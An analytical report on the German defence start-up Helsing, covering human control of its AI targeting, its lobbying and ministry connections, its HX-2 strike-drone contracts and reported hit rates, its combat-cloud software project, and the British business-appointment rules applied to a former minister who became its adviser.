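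Even with a working link, human approval may be a weak safeguard. Critics of military AI have long argued that tired people under pressure tend to approve whatever a computer suggests. Helsing acknowledges much of this on its ethics page, which lists fatigue, mental load, interface design and how reliable the AI seems as factors that affect how well a human scrutinises it. An operator with dozens of drones in the air would face most of these problems at once.

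Helsing writes that it works on them every day. In the Spiegel interview, Scherf answered that AI spares soldiers from checking footage frame by frame, which leaves them more time to decide, and that artillery fires almost blindly by comparison. He may well be right about artillery. Whether the extra time improves decisions depends on whether commanders let operators use it to decide or give them more drones to manage. The most useful evidence would be how often operators reject a target that the software proposes, and how often those rejections are correct. Without such figures, "full human control" is hard for outsiders to assess.

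### Software, mass and European weapons

Helsing writes on the same page that "defence has become a software problem." A Politico headline in October 2024 put the company's view more strongly: "Wars are won with code". At the press day, Scherf and Reil said that arms makers traditionally build complex machines and add some software, whereas Helsing starts with sensors and autonomy and uses simple machines to carry them.

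Scherf argues that Europe cannot match Russia in soldiers and tanks and should instead look for technology whose effect is 10 or 100 times greater than the resources it takes. His example is Ukraine, which he said had crippled half of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy of its own. He says Europe needs "autonomous mass", meaning large numbers of simple drones running clever software.

Helsing's team told reporters that, according to briefings they had received, the German army could use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a war with Russia. Sixty days of fighting would require 120,000, or closer to 200,000 if Russia destroyed two-fifths of the stocks at the start. These estimates come from a company that sells such systems, but if they are roughly right, manufacturing capacity will matter about as much as software. Helsing seems to agree, as it has started manufacturing too.

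Scherf also wants the weapons to be European. He told Der Spiegel in February 2026 that Europe should be able to defend NATO's eastern flank with purely European means, as far as possible. He called it absurd that European forces often find it easier to buy an American product than a European one, and wanted the EU to reform its procurement rules at once. In 2025 he had argued that Europe must be able to find and track targets without relying on others.

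The worry about dependence on American weapons is reasonable, but Europe cannot replace them all soon. Zu Fürstenberg, whose firm has a stake in Helsing, said it still made sense to rely on the United States for the Patriot air defence system and the F-35 fighter. Scherf's phrase "as far as possible" allows for such exceptions. He also has a financial interest in reducing this dependence, because European forces that bought fewer American weapons would have more money to spend on Helsing's.

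Helsing is partly American-funded. In July 2025 Reil said that EU investors still owned 80 per cent of it, while IMI, an anti-militarist group, describes it as heavily dependent on private American money. Both claims can be true, because later investors usually pay more for a smaller share. Reil's figure also predates the 2026 round, in which several large American investors took part.

### Weapons before orders

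IMI's *Neue Waffen, neues Geld?* (2025), a study of German defence start-ups, warns of a dangerous merging of the technology industry, the war economy and venture capital, and of its influence on politics. According to Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie*, Helsing uses billions from private investors to develop weapons before any state has ordered them. Those investors will get a good return only if governments later buy in bulk. The company therefore has a financial reason to present the threat as urgent and restraint as dangerous, whether or not its founders believe this.

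Scherf argued along these lines at the press day, where he complained that Europeans discuss military AI mainly in terms of risk and said that restraint without the ability to act is "nothing more than weakness". He may be right about Russia, which had invaded a neighbour before most of Helsing's investors arrived. But because Helsing sells drones, governments have a reason to get their threat assessments from someone without that commercial interest.

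Helsing replies that its model moves risk from the taxpayer to the investor. Its managers say that firms like theirs spend 30 to 40 per cent on research and development, against about 3 per cent at traditional arms companies that wait for a contract. The risk was evident when Helsing closed its underwater glider factory in Plymouth after losing a Royal Navy contract to Ocean Infinity.

Scherf compares this approach to the pandemic, when some companies began work on vaccines without waiting for state contracts. Some companies did, but governments soon gave several of them large grants and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The comparison partly supports IMI's argument that companies like Helsing cannot last without good relations with government and long-term purchase guarantees.

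## Helsing's access to the ministry and its drone contract

Scherf left the ministry eight years before Helsing announced the HX-2 drone in December 2024, but critics suspect that his old post helped the company win its first order for German strike drones, which the Bundestag's budget committee approved in February 2026. Plenty of information about the order is public, but much less is public about who at Helsing met whom at the ministry.

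### What reporters and campaigners have found

German Foreign Policy's *‘Resilience factories’* describes Helsing as "known to be extremely well connected", but its only evidence is Scherf's time as an armaments official. It does not name any meeting he arranged or decision he influenced. In an article for IMI, Marischka calls Helsing's rise rapid and somewhat dubious, noting that the company won its part in the Eurofighter upgrade in mid-2023, only two years after its founding. That is quick for the arms business, but it does not show how Helsing got the work. Neither article includes a reply from Helsing or the ministry.

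Marischka does document one contact, a talk on the war in Ukraine that Scherf gave in 2023 at a trade fair held by AFCEA Bonn, an association for military information technology. Its chairman, Brigadier General Armin Fleischmann, was also serving in the Bundeswehr's cyber branch, which Scherf helped to build, according to his biographies. Another IMI article describes such associations as places where arms companies can influence politicians and officials. Helsing's competitors can join them too, so membership gives Helsing access but not necessarily an advantage over other companies.

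The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, also publicly praised Helsing's agreement with the car parts maker Schaeffler to produce drones in large numbers, calling it "an excellent example for many others", according to Resilience Media's *Helsing turns to automaker Schaeffler to scale drones*. Such praise is useful to a company that wants orders from his ministry. But Pistorius was arguing for closer ties between civilian and defence industry, and Schaeffler is a large employer that many German politicians would be glad to be seen with.

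### The lobby register and the government's answers

Helsing joined the Bundestag's lobby register on 28 February 2022. It reported spending between 150,001 and 160,000 euros on lobbying that year, according to its register entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023). For 2023 it reported 360,001 to 370,000 euros in lobbying expenses and the equivalent of 2.25 full-time staff, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024).

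In 2025 Helsing replaced this entry with two. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) for Helsing Germany GmbH lists spending of 520,001 to 530,000 euros and 2.3 full-time staff for that year. The *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) for the parent company, Helsing SE, lists no more than 10,000 euros and 0.01 full-time staff. Together they spent about three and a half times as much as Helsing had in 2022.

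Helsing's lobbying spending rose by more than 40 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the number of staff hardly changed. One reason may be that Helsing now also pays others to lobby for it. Both current entries mention this, but in 2024 the company stated that it did all its lobbying itself. The sums are still small compared with its contracts, as half a million euros is about 0.2 per cent of the first HX-2 order.

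The register leaves out most of what is needed to judge Scherf's influence. It lists no meetings, so it does not show which officials Helsing's people met or what they discussed. Scherf appears as a managing director of Helsing SE but not among its named lobbyists, although an early investor called him the company's key link to government. His ministry post is too old to fall under the register's five-year disclosure rule. Both companies report that they are not lobbying on any specific law or regulation, which may well be true, but the ministry can buy a drone without changing either.

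The government's answers to parliament have a similar gap. Members asked which arms companies had advised federal ministries on procurement, the defence budget and arms exports since 2017. The government answered that none had, but it used the budget committee's definition of external advice and support, which is meant for consultancy services. A meeting in which Scherf explained to a state secretary why the Bundeswehr needed strike drones would probably not count, however much it affected the ministry's plans.

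### The drone wall

In March 2025 Scherf proposed a "drone wall" on NATO's eastern flank, with tens of thousands of strike drones, and satellites and reconnaissance drones to find their targets. He said Europe could build it within a year and that it could replace minefields, because it would stop enemy forces while letting friendly troops through. The broadcaster n-tv reported the proposal on 23 March, shortly after Germany lifted its constitutional debt limit for defence spending and while the CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats were negotiating a coalition.

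IMI traced what followed through press reports. On 31 March the business newspaper Handelsblatt quoted Martin Karkour, head of sales at the drone maker Quantum Systems, who also thought a drone wall was possible within a year. He said his company could quadruple its production in that time. On 3 April the ministry announced that it would sign contracts within days for attack drones for the Bundeswehr. A week later the inspector general, Carsten Breuer, said he wanted troops firing loitering munitions before the end of the year.

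Marischka infers that the industry's interests were determining strategy. In a later IMI article he argues that start-ups and their investors first build factories and then use the media to pressure politicians to buy. Helsing had announced in February 2025 that its first factory could make 1,000 drones a month. Marischka also criticises the ministry for making the decision during coalition talks, with almost no parliamentary scrutiny, and for classifying the manufacturers and quantities when a member of the Left later asked about them.

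The secrecy is a fair complaint, but the dates do not suggest that Scherf's proposal led to the purchase. Only eleven days separate the n-tv report from the ministry's announcement. If the ministry was about to sign contracts, it must have chosen suppliers and negotiated terms before most people had heard of Scherf's drone wall. His proposal may have made the purchase easier to defend in public, or he may have known the purchase was coming. If Helsing influenced the decision, it probably did so earlier and in private.

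Six NATO countries that border Russia, including Poland and the Baltic states, had announced a "drone wall" in May 2024, before Scherf used the phrase. Theirs was mainly for surveillance and for stopping hostile drones, while Scherf proposed one made largely of strike drones, which Helsing sells. Reil told Bloomberg that 100,000 HX-2s would rule out a land invasion of Europe once and for all. At the price Germany has since agreed to pay, they would cost about six billion euros. The Bundeswehr's first order is for fewer than 5,000.

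### Reports of poor performance

The armed forces of Germany, France and Britain were testing the HX-2 by July 2025. The German ministry was also considering Virtus, a loitering munition from the Berlin start-up Stark Defence, and another from Rheinmetall. Helsing and Stark came out ahead, although both had suffered setbacks in the field, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Helsing's drones already had a mixed reputation. According to IMI, Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the drones Helsing had supplied to Ukraine were overpriced, fell far short of expectations and had "glitchy" software that the company updated about once a week. Most of these drones were probably the earlier HF-1, so the criticism only partly applies to the HX-2.

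In January 2026, Politico reported that the HX-2 had hit its target in five of 14 attempts in Ukraine, and other media described problems at launch and faulty AI functions, according to Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026). Helsing rejected the criticism, and the members of parliament responsible for the defence budget saw no risk to the purchase. IMI cites a similar figure from the newspaper Welt, of hits or near misses in about 40 per cent of one Ukrainian unit's missions, though it is unclear which Helsing drone the unit was flying.

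Five hits in 14 flights is 36 per cent, but with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be between 13 and 65 per cent. Even a 13 per cent hit rate would not make the drone useless. At roughly 61,500 euros each and a 36 per cent hit rate, the Bundeswehr would spend about 170,000 euros on drones for every hit, which is cheap for a tank but expensive for a van. The reported AI faults are more worrying for Helsing, because its software is supposed to make a simple drone worth buying.

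### What parliament approved

In February 2026, the ministry asked the budget committee to approve two contracts of about 269 million euros each, one for Helsing and one for Stark. DroneXL (2026) used figures from the Financial Times, which had seen the documents, to correct an earlier report that the two contracts totalled 600 million euros. Other reports put the total at 536 or 540 million because they round differently.

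The documents also contained options to buy more. According to Resilience Media, these could expand Helsing's contract to 1.46 billion euros and Stark's to 2.86 billion. The Jerusalem Post describes the 1.46 billion as an addition to Helsing's first order, which is almost certainly a mistake. The two expanded contracts add up to 4.32 billion, which matches the 4.3 billion that Arab News' *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026) gives for the whole framework. Adding the first orders would bring the total to nearly 4.9 billion.

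The number of drones is officially secret. Particle.news' *Germany Poised to Order Armed Drones*, which summarises Business Insider and Politico, reports 4,350 HX-2s for 267.7 million euros, with options for up to 20,000 more. Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the figures at about 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones.

| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus |
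|---|---|---|
| First order | €269 million | €269 million |
| Reported number of drones | about 4,300 | about 2,200 |
| Average cost per drone | about €62,600 | about €122,300 |
| Maximum the ministry proposed | €1.46 billion | €2.86 billion |
| Maximum without new approval | €1 billion | €1 billion |

Resilience Media wrote that nobody yet knew why Stark's contract had the higher maximum. At the average costs implied by the reported quantities, each maximum would buy about 23,400 drones, so the ministry may have wanted the same number from both companies. These averages are rough because the contracts may also pay for launchers, training or spare parts.

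The committee approved the first orders on 25 February, but not everything the ministry had requested. It capped each contract at one billion euros and required new parliamentary approval for anything beyond that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The ministry must also report to parliament on further spending under the seven-year agreements, according to DroneXL. The cap removed nearly a third of Helsing's possible revenue and almost two-thirds of Stark's.

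The reported political objection came from some members who criticised the American billionaire Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026). Grosswald identifies the Greens among these critics. The Greens had helped to force the inquiry into the ministry's consultants, so they had good reason to know about Scherf's past.

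The ministry also wanted an innovation clause in the contracts to keep the drones up to date for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). Such a clause makes sense for a weapon whose software may need changing every few weeks. It also means the Bundeswehr could receive drones that differ a good deal from those members of parliament read about in January.

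After the February vote, Rheinmetall was still being considered as a third supplier, according to dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026). The ministry later asked the committee to approve a Rheinmetall contract as well, initially worth about 300 million euros, as Tassev reported in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt.

The drones are for the 45th Armoured Brigade, the German unit in Lithuania. Grosswald puts the first deliveries in early 2027, more than a year later than Breuer had hoped. The first HX-2 order would last a little over two days at a rate of 2,000 drones a day, Helsing's upper estimate for a war with Russia.

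### The combat-aircraft software

Helsing's next big German project came out of the failure of the Future Combat Air System, a Franco-German fighter programme that collapsed in June 2026 after a long dispute between Airbus and the French company Dassault over who should lead the work. Germany decided to go ahead alone with the software meant to connect crewed aircraft, drones and sensors. Stan (2026), in *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract*, cited documents seen by Politico and reported that Berlin was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing.

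The budget committee approved the project in July. According to CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026), which reproduces a text from the Bundeswehr's armaments press office, the project is worth more than 220 million euros, much less than the 580 million figure. That sum also covers two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft and two ground control stations. Helsing is developing the software with other German companies, so its own share may be smaller. The 580 million may include later stages or options, as the drone figures did, but no published breakdown confirms this. For now, 220 million is the better figure for the project.

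In November 2026 Helsing handed the source code to the procurement office in Koblenz. The Bundeswehr can now use and change it for future weapons, and other companies can develop modules for it. This makes the state less dependent on Helsing than a closed system would, though Helsing's engineers still know the code best. The company had relevant experience, having received nearly four million euros from the EU for work on common standards for air combat systems.

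### Access or competition

If Scherf's time at the ministry gave Helsing an advantage, the most convincing explanation is what he learned there about procurement. He would know what worries officials about a new weapon and what a submission to the budget committee has to contain. A rival could hire someone with similar knowledge, but few start-ups have such a person among their founders. Such an advantage is legal, hard to measure and does not depend on favours from anyone at the ministry.

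There is less evidence of favours. Suder left the ministry in 2018 and von der Leyen in 2019, and Pistorius is the third defence minister since von der Leyen. Career officials who worked with Scherf may still be there, but no published account names one who helped Helsing. The ministry also gave Stark a first order equal to Helsing's and proposed a higher maximum for Stark, which makes favouritism towards Helsing less likely.

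However, the parallel orders do not prove that the competition was fair. Once the ministry decided to buy from Rheinmetall too, all three companies were in line for a contract, so it is hard to tell from the orders whether one of them had help. The trial results and the ministry's reasons for choosing each drone would be better evidence. If the HX-2 did well against the others, Helsing had little need for Scherf's contacts.

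Helsing lost the Royal Navy contract even though it had good political connections in Britain too, including a former armed forces minister among its advisers. The loss is only weak evidence about Scherf's influence in Berlin.

### James Heappey and the British rules

James Heappey was Britain's armed forces minister until spring 2024. When he wanted to become a part-time, paid senior adviser to Helsing, he had to apply to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which examined jobs that former ministers planned to take. Its published reply, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), describes his dealings with the company in detail.

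Heappey had met Helsing's chief executive twice while in office. At one meeting they discussed fitting Ukraine's Soviet-era tanks with AI, and at the other, at an arms fair in September 2023, Helsing briefed him on maritime technology. The defence ministry confirmed that he had made no decisions specific to Helsing, though he had influenced a 2023 policy paper that made AI a priority for the armed forces. Helsing won its contracts with the ministry more than six months after he left. In July 2024, between leaving office and applying for the job, he was paid to chair a dinner for Helsing.

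ACOBA saw limited risk that the job was a reward for past decisions, but it was concerned about his contacts and what he had learned about other companies. For two years from his last day in office, he was not to lobby the British government or allied armed forces for Helsing, help with bids for their contracts or advise the company on the British defence market. He was also not to use contacts from his time as minister to win business from other governments. Helsing accepted the conditions in writing and made compliance part of his contract.

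No comparable document exists for Scherf, so the public knows more about two conversations between Heappey and Helsing than about Scherf's dealings with his former ministry over five years of building the company. Heappey was a minister who joined Helsing little more than a year after leaving office, while Scherf was an official who co-founded it more than four years after leaving the ministry. A two-year limit like Heappey's would not have stopped Scherf from founding Helsing, but it could have restricted his work for McKinsey's defence clients in 2017 and 2018.

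The British system also had weaknesses. ACOBA relied heavily on what Heappey, Helsing and the ministry told it, and it could only advise. Heappey had been out of office for more than 15 months when ACOBA wrote to him, so the two-year conditions had less than nine months left and expired in spring 2026.
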